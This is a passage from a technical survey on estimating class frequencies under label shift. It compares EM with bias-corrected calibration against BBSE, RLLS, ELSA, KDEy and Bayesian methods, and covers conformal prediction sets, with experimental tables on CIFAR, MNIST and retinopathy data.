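| BCTS | 10%, from either | 1.0 | 2.0 | 69% |
| Correct values | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 69% |

Temperature scaling with label-based frequencies gives a weight of 10, so EM estimates that everyone is sick. A low score now means a 10% chance of sickness, the same as the assumed source frequency, so it isn't evidence either way. A high score is strong evidence of sickness. Since no score is evidence of health, the likelihood is highest when everyone is sick. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, even though the population hasn't changed.

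Using the average predictions removes the false alarm, but the probabilities are still wrong. When sickness doubles, EM detects only half of the increase and still adjusts the high score to 94% when it should be 69%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* makes the general point that agreement between the average prediction and the source frequency does not make EM consistent, because it concerns only the average.

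Averaging is still useful when there are no labels. The paper applied EM in this way to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for any options the user supplies. Under simulated shift, EM reduced the calibration error of Jev's top prediction by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks on which Jev was worst calibrated. Recalibration with labelled data reduced this error much further.

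Alexandari and colleagues conjecture that bias does so much damage because the weight is a ratio with the source frequency in its denominator. The same error therefore distorts the weight of a rare class more than that of a common one. In the example, temperature scaling over-predicts sickness by 14.4 percentage points. This raises the weight to 2.4 after one round for a class that makes up 10% of the source, but would raise it to only 1.3 for a class that makes up half.

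### The retinopathy result

The failure also occurs with real images. Alexandari and colleagues used retinal photographs graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (the most severe diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes). Healthy eyes made up 73% of the source data. They resampled the test images so that healthy eyes made up 50% or 90%, then measured how much EM changed a trained network's accuracy. The table gives the median change in percentage points over 100 trials, each with 1,000 calibration images.

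| Recalibration | 50% healthy, labels | 50% healthy, predictions | 90% healthy, labels | 90% healthy, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Temperature scaling | −65.1 | +2.3 | −91.9 | +2.0 |
| Vector scaling without bias terms | −4.6 | +4.1 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| BCTS | +4.7 | +4.7 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Vector scaling | +4.4 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

Temperature scaling with label-based frequencies lowered accuracy by 64.5 to 91.9 percentage points across all sample sizes. A loss of 91.9 points leaves an accuracy of at most 8.1%, on a set where 90% of the eyes are healthy, so EM must have moved nearly all the healthy eyes into a disease grade. As in the two-score example, temperature scaling was far worse than no recalibration. When the frequencies came from averaging the predictions instead, accuracy rose slightly.

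With BCTS and vector scaling, the choice of source frequencies did not affect median accuracy, because the fitted biases make the two sets of frequencies match on the calibration data. The averaging rule is therefore mainly a safeguard for outputs that are still systematically biased. It takes no extra effort, and Zhang and colleagues also cite it as the better choice.

### Log loss is a better guide than calibration error

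Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling because it did well on expected calibration error (ECE), which they calculated from the top prediction only. Vector scaling tended to do slightly worse. This ranking is misleading for label shift. Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 calibration images. They measured ECE and log loss on unshifted test images, then used EM to estimate the class weights under the strongest of three degrees of random shift. All figures are medians over 100 experiments.

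| Recalibration | ECE | Log loss | Mean squared error of EM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 0.299 | 0.0105 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.07% | 0.292 | 0.0094 |
| Vector scaling without bias terms | 1.09% | 0.277 | 0.0014 |
| Vector scaling | 1.18% | 0.276 | 0.0006 |
| BCTS | 1.05% | 0.274 | 0.0004 |

The five rows rank in the same order by log loss as by the error of the weights, but not by ECE. Temperature scaling has a lower ECE than vector scaling, yet its weights have about 15 times the error. Temperature scaling removes most of the uncorrected network's ECE but hardly improves the weights.

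ECE and log loss also rank two other methods in opposite orders on the retinopathy data. With 500 calibration images, vector scaling without bias terms had a lower ECE than BCTS (1.96% against 2.16%) but a higher log loss (0.542 against 0.513). When 90% of the eyes were healthy, the weights from this form of vector scaling had four times the error of those from BCTS.

The two-score test with 10% sick people shows how this can happen. After temperature scaling, every top prediction has a probability of 0.9 and 90% of them are right, so the ECE is zero. The ECE is also zero after BCTS. Log loss differs, at 0.33 for temperature scaling and 0.18 for BCTS, because it depends on the probability given to each person's true class.

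Alexandari and colleagues also tested log loss and ECE as ways of choosing a recalibration method. In each experiment, they selected the method that scored best on each measure on unshifted data, then ran EM. A developer could do the same, since it requires no target labels. The largest difference came on CIFAR-10 when one class made up 90% of the target data. With 4,000 calibration images, choosing by ECE gave weights with 59 times the error of those from choosing by log loss. Accuracy differed much less, with a gain of 16.4 points for ECE and 17.0 for log loss, because a large error in the weights often leaves the most probable class unchanged.

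Choosing by log loss was better in most comparisons, but not all. For example, under the strongest random shift with 4,000 images, choosing by ECE gave a median accuracy gain of 5.85 points, against 5.78 for log loss. The choice usually made little difference for BBSE, as expected, because BBSE does not rely on calibrated scores.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that even as a measure of calibration, ECE can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. The paper instead gives priority to log loss and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

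Log loss becomes infinite if even one case gives the true class a probability of zero. Jev's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, and the true class gets exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the task. The researchers replaced these zeros with a tiny positive number, but the size of that number then largely determined the log loss. The Brier score avoids this problem.

Log loss is also insensitive to bias in the predictions for very rare classes. If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, giving every case a probability of 0.3% instead of 0.1% raises the log loss by less than 0.001, but it triples the average prediction that EM depends on. So it is worth comparing the average prediction for each class with the class's share of the labels, on source cases not used for calibration.

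## How does bias-corrected calibration compare with other methods?

EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) became the standard baseline for label shift in 2020, when Alexandari and colleagues compared it with BBSE and its regularized version, RLLS. They knew of no earlier comparison of EM with either method.

### The 2020 comparison

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the retinal photographs from the previous section. Every method used the same number of labelled source images, to calibrate the network or to measure its confusion matrix, and an equal number of unlabelled target images. Each of these two sets contained 2,000 to 8,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 7,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 500 to 1,500 for the retinal photographs.

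For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers mostly drew the target class frequencies at random from a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that controls how uneven they are. In a ten-class example from Zhang and colleagues, one class made up 44% of the target data under a strong shift, and six classes made up less than 1% each. Under a mild shift, every class made up between 6% and 13%.

The error is the squared difference between the estimated and true class weights, averaged over the classes. The table gives the median over 100 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 images.

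| Method | Strong shift | Medium shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, no calibration | 0.00795 | 0.00147 | 0.00060 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00148 | 0.00058 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00043 | 0.00047 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.00040 | 0.00045 |
| Soft RLLS, no calibration | 0.00090 | 0.00057 | 0.00047 |

Each class makes up 10% of the source, so an error of 0.00795 means that the estimated frequencies are typically off by 0.9 percentage points. Soft RLLS reduces this to 0.3 points and EM with BCTS to 0.15. Under a strong shift, EM without bias terms does much worse than RLLS, but adding them brings its squared error down to a quarter of RLLS's. Under a mild shift, EM with bias terms and RLLS have equal error. Calibrating the network first hardly helped RLLS, whose error under the strong shift was 0.00093 with BCTS.

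The advantage was larger when a single class made up 90% of the target data. EM with BCTS had about a seventh of the error of uncalibrated soft RLLS on CIFAR-10 and a tenth on MNIST. When one MNIST class shrank to 1%, the errors were nearly the same (0.00052 and 0.00057).

Results on the retinal photographs were more mixed. When healthy eyes made up 90% of the target data, EM needed calibration to beat RLLS. With 1,500 images, BCTS reduced EM's error from 0.057 to 0.010, compared with 0.024 for uncalibrated soft RLLS. When healthy eyes made up 50%, EM beat RLLS even without calibration, and with 500 images BCTS slightly increased EM's error, from 0.35 to 0.40.

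Better weights improved accuracy only a little. On CIFAR-10 under the strong shift, BCTS reduced the squared error of the weights by a factor of 36, but the accuracy gain from adapting the network rose from 5.3 to just 5.75 percentage points.

The published comparison is limited to the weights that each method estimates and does not cover the classifiers it would produce. The BBSE and RLLS weights were intended for retraining the classifier, but Alexandari and colleagues did not retrain any networks, because retraining takes a lot of computation and class weights have little lasting effect on deep networks. They also tried putting the BBSE and RLLS weights into Bayes' rule. This sometimes lowered accuracy when the network was uncalibrated, and EM with bias-corrected calibration still did best, but they did not publish those figures.

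Second, they drew the target images with replacement. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a target of 8,000 images with 90% from one class contains each image of that class about seven times on average. Zhang and colleagues argue that this repetition makes results less robust, and they drew their own target sets without replacement.

Garg and colleagues confirmed the main result on CIFAR-10 with a different network, and on MNIST and artificial data. EM with BCTS had a lower error than BBSE and RLLS at every target size and degree of shift tested. Its squared error was between a half and a tenth of theirs, and its advantage was largest under strong shifts.

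### Why maximum likelihood does better

To find the weights, EM maximizes a likelihood using each case's full list of class probabilities, while the basic version of BBSE solves linear equations using only the predicted class. Garg and colleagues tested whether the input or the estimation method matters by giving maximum likelihood only the predicted classes, as in BBSE.

Recalibrating the classifier with its confusion matrix gave all images with the same predicted class the same probabilities. These probabilities are canonically calibrated, apart from sampling noise, but they no longer distinguish doubtful images from clear ones within a predicted class.

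With this coarser input, maximum likelihood had about the same error as BBSE in every setting tested. It did better only with finer probabilities. So BBSE loses accuracy by discarding information, not by solving linear equations.

A test with four possible results shows what it discards. Suppose half the source is sick and the results have these frequencies:

| Result | Sick people | Healthy people |
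|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 40% | 2% |
| Weak positive | 30% | 28% |
| Weak negative | 28% | 30% |
| Strong negative | 2% | 40% |

A weak result gives almost no information about whether someone is sick, but hard BBSE counts weak and strong positives alike because the predicted class is "sick" for both. Soft BBSE averages the probabilities, so a strong positive counts for more. The next table gives the standard error of the estimated share of sick people, in percentage points, for 1,000 target patients. The calculation uses the usual large-sample formulas and treats the frequencies above as known exactly.

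| Sick people in the target | Hard BBSE | Soft BBSE | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

When the class frequencies have not changed, soft BBSE is as precise as maximum likelihood. When only 5% of people are sick, its squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood. Strong positives are rare in that case, so their number varies little by chance and is the best guide to how many people are sick. Maximum likelihood gives strong positives more weight as they become rarer, while soft BBSE keeps their weight fixed. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where EM with BCTS and soft RLLS performed equally well under a mild shift, but EM with BCTS did much better under a strong one.

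Garg and colleagues also varied the amount of information directly. They generated data from two normal distributions, so they knew the true posteriors. They then sorted the posteriors into equal-sized bins and replaced each one with the average of its bin. As the number of bins grew, the error of maximum likelihood fell and the likelihood curved more sharply around its peak, so the data ruled out more of the wrong weights. With real data, the number of bins is limited because calibrating each one requires labelled cases, and too many bins lead to overfitting.

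The error bound from the previous section splits EM's error into sampling error and miscalibration error. For the version of the two-score test that outputs 0.99 and 0.01, the miscalibration error is 5.5 percentage points. With 1,000 target patients, the sampling error is typically about 1.4 points. Ten times as many patients would reduce the sampling error to 0.4 points but leave the miscalibration error unchanged.

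BBSE can be seen as calibrating very coarsely, which removes the miscalibration error but increases the sampling error. BCTS is designed to keep both errors small, and it does if one bias per class and a temperature are enough to make the network's probabilities roughly correct.

### Estimators that need no calibration

Two later methods try to keep the fine information without requiring calibrated scores. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, start from the fact that the BBSE equations work for any function h of the features. Under label shift,

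average of w(y)h(x) over the source = average of h(x) over the target.

Hard BBSE uses an h that records the predicted class, and soft BBSE uses the classifier's probabilities. ELSA (efficient label shift adaptation) chooses h to reduce the sampling error. It takes the differences between the probability of each class and that of a reference class, and divides them by

Σₖ w(k)²p(k|x)/π + Σₖ w(k)p(k|x)/(1 − π),

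where π is the share of source cases in the combined data. The second sum is the total from the correction formula, which is large for features that have become more common in the target. ELSA therefore gives more influence to cases of a kind that has become rarer, much as maximum likelihood does with the strong positives above. Because the formula contains the unknown weights, ELSA starts with a guess and solves the equations repeatedly.

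If the classifier's probabilities are wrong, h is no longer the most efficient choice, but the equation still holds. So unlike EM's estimate, this one still converges to the true weights, as long as h distinguishes the classes.

In experiments modelled on those of 2020, ELSA clearly beat BBSE, RLLS and uncalibrated EM. For example, on MNIST with 5,000 images and a medium shift, its squared error was 0.00088, compared with 0.00157 for RLLS. ELSA was about as accurate as calibrated EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but faster. On a laptop, it took less than 2.5 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while EM took about 10 seconds with BCTS and over 20 with vector scaling.

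A difference of a few seconds rarely matters, but not having to choose a calibration method is convenient, especially when someone needs only the class frequencies. Correcting individual probabilities with Bayes' rule requires calibrating the classifier anyway.

*Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) introduces KDEy, which models how the classifier's outputs are distributed within each class. For each class, it places a small, smooth bump at the output of every labelled case and adds the bumps up. It then looks for the mixture of these class distributions that best matches the target outputs. Like BBSE, KDEy does not need the outputs to be correct probabilities, because it uses them only as features.

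Earlier methods of this type used a separate histogram for each entry in the list of probabilities, which loses the relationships between entries. Suppose one class produces only the outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), equally often, and another class produces only the other three orderings, also equally often. The histograms are the same for both classes, because each entry takes each of the three values a third of the time. KDEy instead models the complete list, which in this example always identifies the class.

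KDEy improved on the histogram methods in the paper's experiments, and a version that maximizes the likelihood often beat the best existing maximum-likelihood methods. But KDEy has to estimate a whole distribution for each class, which is harder with more classes and fewer labelled cases per class, whereas BCTS fits only about one number per class.

### Calibrating for the target without labels

BCTS calibrates the network on the source, and Bayes' rule then adapts the calibrated probabilities to the target. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses a temperature that minimizes an estimate of the calibration error on the target. The same group introduced this estimate a year earlier in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*.

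Measuring calibration normally requires labels, because one has to know how many of the people with a given score are sick. Under label shift, the source labels can supply this number. The estimator works as follows:

1. Estimate the class weights with an existing method such as RLLS or EM.
2. Group the source and target cases by score.
3. In each group, multiply the share of all source cases that are in the group and sick by the weight of sickness, then divide by the share of all target cases in the group. This estimates how many of the group's target cases are sick.
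4. Compare the result with the score.

For the high score of the two-score test, step 3 gives 69%, the same as the confusion matrix did earlier. The score of 0.9 is therefore 21 percentage points too high, and the low score is 7 points too high. Weighting the two groups by size gives a root-mean-square error of 12 points, and this calculation uses no target labels.

Choosing a temperature by this measure can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot replace Bayes' rule, because a temperature cannot lower both scores at once. In this example, the estimated error is lowest when the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves both scores unchanged even though they are too high. The estimator is also useful outside LaSCal, for example to check whether corrected probabilities are plausible. However, its accuracy depends on its weights, and Popordanoska and colleagues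 found that its estimates improved when they used the true weights.

### Robustness to cases that do not belong

A target sample may include cases that belong to none of the known classes, such as blank images or patients with an unrelated disease. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, a revised version of *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), proves that a small number of such cases cannot do much harm to the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the source posteriors are correct and a share ε of the target cases comes from some other distribution, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

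‖q̂ − q‖² ≤ A · (ε + [k log(m/k) + t]/m).

The left-hand side is the squared total error of the estimated class frequencies, m is the number of target cases, k is the number of classes and A is a constant. The true class frequencies among the uncontaminated cases are q. The second term is present even in clean data, so contamination matters only when ε is about as large as that term or larger. With 10 classes and 8,000 cases, k log(m/k)/m is about 0.8%.

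The result holds whatever the foreign cases look like, and its proof also applies to isolated outliers. An earlier guarantee, for a family of methods that includes BBSE, covered only a particular type of contamination. Lecestre connects the newer result to a 2002 remark by Saerens and colleagues that EM seemed more robust than the confusion-matrix method.

This is weaker support for the baseline than it may appear. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error of maximum likelihood but no lower limit on the error of BBSE, so it does not prove that one is more robust than the other. If 1% of the target cases in the two-score test were foreign and all scored 0.9, both methods would estimate that 20.9% of people are sick. The theorem does show that small contamination causes small errors, but the constants in its proof are so large (one is 2.1 million) that the bound cannot supply a margin of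 error for a real sample.

### When the baseline is hard to beat

EM with BCTS or vector scaling compares best with other methods when the shift is large, the classifier is accurate and there are several hundred labelled cases per class for calibration. Its advantage shrinks or disappears when the shift is mild, and is less reliable in three other circumstances.

**Many classes.** On CIFAR-100, EM with BCTS still won clearly under a strong shift, with half the squared error of RLLS on the same calibrated network (0.116 against 0.236, with 10,000 images). Under a mild shift, the order depended on the amount of data:

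| Labelled and target images, each | EM with BCTS | Soft RLLS with BCTS |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.092 | 0.109 |
| 8,500 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.073 |

RLLS's error fell steadily, while EM's hardly changed. This would be expected if most of EM's remaining error came from miscalibration that BCTS cannot remove, since more data reduces only the sampling error. Vector scaling has almost twice as many parameters as BCTS but did no better under the mild shift, with an error of 0.090 at 10,000 images.

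Rare source classes may add to the difficulty. Popordanoska and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, and used a balanced target. Their calibration-error estimates were more accurate with weights from RLLS than with those from BBSE, ELSA or EM with BCTS. This tests the weights only indirectly, through the accuracy of those estimates, but it reverses the usual setting, in which the source is balanced.

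Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani reassessed EM and reached a more negative conclusion: it helps only with very few classes and calibrated outputs. The CIFAR-100 results show that a large number of classes does not by itself make EM fail. However, those results came from image networks calibrated with at least 7,000 labelled images and a separate bias for each class, so they do not contradict the finding that EM can fail on other classifiers with less suitable calibration.

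The LeQua public competitions in quantification, which began in 2022, test methods on Amazon product reviews. Teams estimate the class frequencies in thousands of unlabelled samples, with two classes in one task and 28 product categories in another. In 2022, EM was the strongest of the standard methods that the organizers ran for comparison, which makes it a good baseline for text as well, but the best teams did better.

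**Little labelled data.** Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP, their method of updating the class frequencies one case at a time, with different numbers of labelled images. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10, in thousandths. "Counting" means taking the share of target cases predicted to be in each class, without correction.

| Shift | Labelled images | Counting | Hard RLLS, no calibration | EM, BCTS | EM, vector scaling | LEIP, vector scaling |
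|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 53.2 | 6.68 | 4.97 | 2.83 | 2.32 |
| Strong | 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.61 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Mild | 1,000 | 1.41 | 2.66 | 3.94 | 4.25 | 2.20 |
| Mild | 4,000 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

Every correction is far better than counting the network's predictions when the shift is strong, but counting beats all of them when the shift is mild and there are 1,000 labelled images, or about 100 per class. The network classifies most images correctly, so its predictions already reflect most of the change, and a calibration or confusion matrix fitted to so few images is noisy enough to add more error than the correction removes. On MNIST, counting beat EM with BCTS under a mild shift even with 2,000 labelled images.

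LEIP had a lower error than EM in every test with BCTS or vector scaling. The improvement was small under strong shifts with vector scaling, but LEIP often halved the error under mild shifts. Without bias terms, LEIP mostly shared EM's weakness. On CIFAR-10 under a strong shift, with 4,000 labelled images and no calibration, the errors were 9.4 for LEIP, 10.4 for EM and 2.6 for RLLS. The evidence for LEIP comes from only two data sets, and networks are very accurate on both.

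The table also shows that BCTS does not always beat vector scaling, the other bias-corrected method. Under the strong shift with 4,000 images, BCTS had nearly three times the error of vector scaling and slightly more than uncalibrated RLLS. Alexandari and colleagues had found the two bias-corrected methods about equal. Comparing the two methods' log loss on held-out source data is therefore safer than always choosing BCTS.

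Zhang and colleagues also disagree with the 2020 paper about how to turn estimated class frequencies into weights. They got better results by dividing by the class frequencies counted from the source labels than by the average predictions, especially without bias-corrected calibration. But their source classes were about equally common, and dividing by the average predictions helped on the retinal photographs, where most classes are rare. The better choice may therefore depend on how balanced the source is.

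**Weak classifiers.** If a classifier barely distinguishes two classes, no method can estimate their frequencies precisely, and any remaining miscalibration has a larger effect. On the retinal photographs with 50% healthy eyes, EM with BCTS was the best method available, with less than half the error of uncalibrated soft RLLS at 1,500 images. It was still inaccurate, as its typical error was 0.44 per weight when the true weight of every disease grade was 1.85.

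LEIP works poorly here because it assumes that confident predictions are nearly always right. ELSA and KDEy avoid the miscalibration error, but they still need outputs that differ between the classes. Hard BBSE also avoids this error, but it is the method most affected by a weak classifier because it treats doubtful and clear cases alike.

Correcting the predictions may not make a classifier more useful, even when the weights are accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that, under strong shifts, the correction raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered average recall, the share of each class's cases that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes. The corrected classifier seldom predicted the classes that had become rare, as with the roads in the satellite image, so finding cases of those classes requires a lower threshold. For milder shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant.

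## How much unlabelled data is needed, and what if frequencies keep changing?

EM and BBSE estimate class frequencies from a sample, so their results have a margin of error, which is easy to calculate for two classes. Suppose a clinic knows exactly how often sick and healthy people get each result on the two-score test, and 26% of its m target patients score 0.9. The standard error of that 26% is √(0.26 × 0.74/m). Converting the share of high scores into the share of sick people involves dividing by 0.80, the difference between the rates of high scores in sick and healthy people, and this enlarges the error. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval around the estimate of 20% is 1.96 × 0.0139/0.80, or 3.4 percentage points either way. With 100 patients, it is about 11 points.

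A test that flags 60% of sick people and 40% of healthy people has a gap of only 0.20, so 1,000 unlabelled patients give an interval of 15 points either way. The clinic would need about 20,500 unlabelled patients to match the better test's 3.4 points. If it could label target patients, 532 labels would give the same precision as 1,000 unlabelled patients with the better test, and 26 labels would give the same precision as 1,000 unlabelled patients with the weaker one.

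In practice, the clinic has to measure the error rates on labelled source patients, which adds a second source of error. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, when 20% of target patients are sick, calculated with the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues.

| Test and labelled source data | 100 target patients | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-score test, error rates known | 10.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
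| Two-score test, 500 patients per class | 11.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Two-score test, 50 patients per class | 13.7 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Weaker test, error rates known | 49 | 15 | 4.9 |

With 500 labelled patients per class, the interval cannot shrink below 2.7 points however many unlabelled patients the clinic adds. The BBSE error bound likewise has one term for the labelled sample and one for the unlabelled sample.

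These figures also assume that patients are independent. Ziegler and Czyż point out in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) that outbreaks violate this assumption. If the 1,000 patients came in households of four whose members were either all sick or all healthy, the first interval would grow from 3.4 to 5.5 points.

For classifiers with many different scores, bootstrapping can replace the formula. It redraws both the labelled and the unlabelled sample with replacement, repeats the estimate hundreds of times and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, compared intervals for several estimators on simulated data with two normally distributed classes. The classifier had an AUROC of either 0.76 or 0.96, and the target sample had 50 or 500 cases. Better classifiers gave shorter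 intervals. Adjusted counting (hard BBSE) gave the longest intervals, while maximum likelihood and the two-class form of soft BBSE gave the shortest. Some histogram-based methods gave short intervals that contained the true frequency too rarely.

The result qualifies Forman's claim that good quantification methods can make do with a much less accurate classifier, because they need more data to do so. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) found that the advantage of their interval method, Precise Quantifier, grew as the classifier improved and as the labelled validation set became larger relative to the target set.

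### Why rare classes are hardest

If only 1% of the target population is sick, the two-score test with known error rates and 1,000 patients has an interval of 2.4 points either way. This is narrower than before, but it runs from zero to more than three times the true frequency. Estimating a frequency to within half its value takes about 115 patients when the frequency is 20% and about 23,000 when it is 1%. If the clinic has measured the false positive rate on 500 healthy people, that measurement alone adds an error of 3.3 points, which more unlabelled data can't reduce.

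A class that is rare in the source causes a different problem, because there are few labelled cases to show how the classifier treats it. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) uses street photographs from the nuImages data set, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers make up 0.15% of the labelled objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, so their weight is about 26. A sample of 1,000 objects from Singapore would contain one or two trailers on average. An error of one percentage point in the Boston frequency would also change the weight by almost 7.

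### Bayesian estimates

The usual interval formulas work poorly near zero. In the earlier example where only 80 of 1,000 people score 0.9, BBSE estimates that −2.5% are sick and EM estimates 0%. Neither estimate shows how many people could be sick. A Bayesian estimate uses the data to update a prior distribution over the possible frequencies. If every frequency is equally likely beforehand and the error rates are known, the updated distribution gives a 95% probability that fewer than about 1.3% are sick.

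Ziegler and Czyż extend this to many classes and unknown error rates. They usually choose Dirichlet distributions as priors. A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to lists of frequencies that add up to one, and has one parameter per class. If all the parameters are 1, every list is equally likely. Larger parameters act like imaginary cases that have already been observed. The model has two parts:

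1. For each true class j, the counts of predictions on labelled source cases provide information about the error rates p(ŷ|j).
2. The counts of predictions on target cases provide information about the total Σⱼ p(ŷ|j)q(j), and so about the target frequencies and the error rates together.

A sampling algorithm then draws many combinations of frequencies and error rates in proportion to how well they fit the prior and the data. It uses only the counts, so a million cases take no more computation per draw than a thousand.

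Because the method never inverts the confusion matrix, it still gives a result when BBSE has no unique solution. In the earlier example of coughs among people who have flu, have colds or are healthy, the Bayesian result spreads over all the mixtures that fit the data. The probabilities within this range come entirely from the prior, so the average of the distribution is not a measurement of the class frequencies, though a wide interval is a useful warning that the data do not determine them.

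In simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled cases and 500 target cases, Ziegler and Czyż's most probable estimate was about as accurate as BBSE across shifts of different sizes. It did better than BBSE when the classifier had fewer possible outputs than there were classes, because it could still estimate the frequencies of the classes that the classifier distinguished.

Reducing each case to a predicted class, as BBSE does, loses information. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) combine a prior with the smooth class distributions of KDEy, which use the classifier's full list of probabilities. If those distributions are slightly wrong, a large target sample can make the result far too certain. They therefore raise the likelihood to the power 1/T, which has the same effect on the posterior's width as dividing the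 number of target cases by T. They choose T on held-out data. They report strong results compared with other Bayesian methods across 42 data sets with 2 to 100 classes.

One can find the uncertainty in the corrected probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to each plausible set of frequencies. For the two-score test with 1,000 target patients, the plausible frequencies run from 16.6% to 23.4%, which puts the corrected probability for a high score between 64% and 73%. With 100 patients, it is between 48% and 80%. If a treatment is worthwhile above a 60% risk, 1,000 patients are enough to decide whether to treat those with a high score, but 100 are too few.

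### Prediction sets with a guarantee

A prediction set also expresses uncertainty, by listing the classes that remain plausible for a case. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier. It scores each labelled case by how untypical its true class looks, for example using one minus the predicted probability of that class. For 95% coverage, it chooses a threshold so that at least 95% of these scores are at or below it, with a small adjustment for sample size. The set for a new case contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

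Before the outbreak in the cough example, the set "healthy" is enough for everyone, since it is right for 99% of people. During the outbreak it is right for only 90%. Podkopaev and Ramdas correct this by weighting each labelled case by its class weight when they choose the threshold. People who cough then get the set "ill or healthy", and the sets contain the true class for 98% of people.

If the weights are exact and label shift holds, this procedure guarantees at least the chosen coverage for any classifier, calibrated or not, and any number of labelled cases. A poor classifier produces larger sets, however. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives this guarantee from a general theorem that also covers covariate shift, where the weights depend on the features instead of the class.

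The guarantee holds on average over all target cases. In the example, the sets contain the true class for every healthy person but only 80% of ill people, because they leave out illness for anyone who does not cough.

With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage only as the amount of data used to estimate them grows to infinity. In their wine-quality experiment, sets based on BBSE weights came close to the chosen coverage but fell slightly short of those based on the true weights.

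They also describe a method that needs no weights and chooses a separate threshold for each class, using only the labelled cases of that class. The coverage then holds within every class, so changes in the class frequencies cannot affect it. The guarantee is exact for finite samples, but the sets are larger. In the cough example at 95% coverage, everyone would get the set "ill or healthy", which is useless. The method also needs enough labelled cases of each class, because at 95% coverage a class with fewer than 19 ends up in every set.

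Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, keep the weights but account for the error in estimating them. They calculate an interval for every entry in the confusion matrix and every target prediction rate, then carry these intervals through each step of solving the BBSE equations. This gives an interval for each weight, and the threshold has to work for any combination of weights within these intervals.

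Podkopaev and Ramdas guarantee coverage on average over all the labelled samples a clinic might have drawn, so a clinic with an unlucky sample could have lower coverage for as long as it uses the threshold. Si and colleagues guarantee that, with a probability chosen in advance, the threshold computed from the clinic's actual samples has at least the desired coverage. Their guarantee requires label shift, an invertible confusion matrix and a classifier accurate enough to keep certain intermediate values positive.

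The method met its guarantee in all the experiments, on five data sets with 100 repetitions each. A version that treated the estimated weights as exact did not, even on a two-class heart-disease data set with 42,000 labelled source cases and as many target cases. But when the shift on CIFAR-10 was small, the method's prediction sets were about as large as those from a much cruder conservative method.

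One reason for large sets is that the intervals grow at each step of the calculation. The same entry of the confusion matrix may take its highest value in one step and its lowest in another, although it has only one true value. Li and colleagues avoid this by describing all the acceptable weights at once. If C⁻ and C⁺ contain the lower and upper limits of the confusion matrix, and b⁻ and b⁺ those of the prediction rates, the weights must satisfy

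C⁺w ≥ b⁻, C⁻w ≤ b⁺ and w ≥ 0.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, finds the smallest and largest values of each weight. In simulations, the earlier intervals were typically about 1.2 times as long as the new ones with two classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200 or more classes. The new calculation took 1.7 seconds for 500 classes.

If the region of weights contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ and the conformal step has an error rate of α, coverage is at least 1 − δ − α. Like the original conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average, but it applies to finite samples and unknown weights. The guarantee requires exact label shift and separate data for training the classifier, estimating the weights and choosing the threshold.

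Li and colleagues tested the label shift assumption in a simulation with five classes. In one version, label shift held. In the other, the features varied 20% more within each class in the target data than in the source data. The table shows the coverage in each version when the goal was 90%.

| Sample size for the weights | Label shift holds: BBSE weights | Label shift holds: intervals | Violated: BBSE weights | Violated: intervals |
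|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

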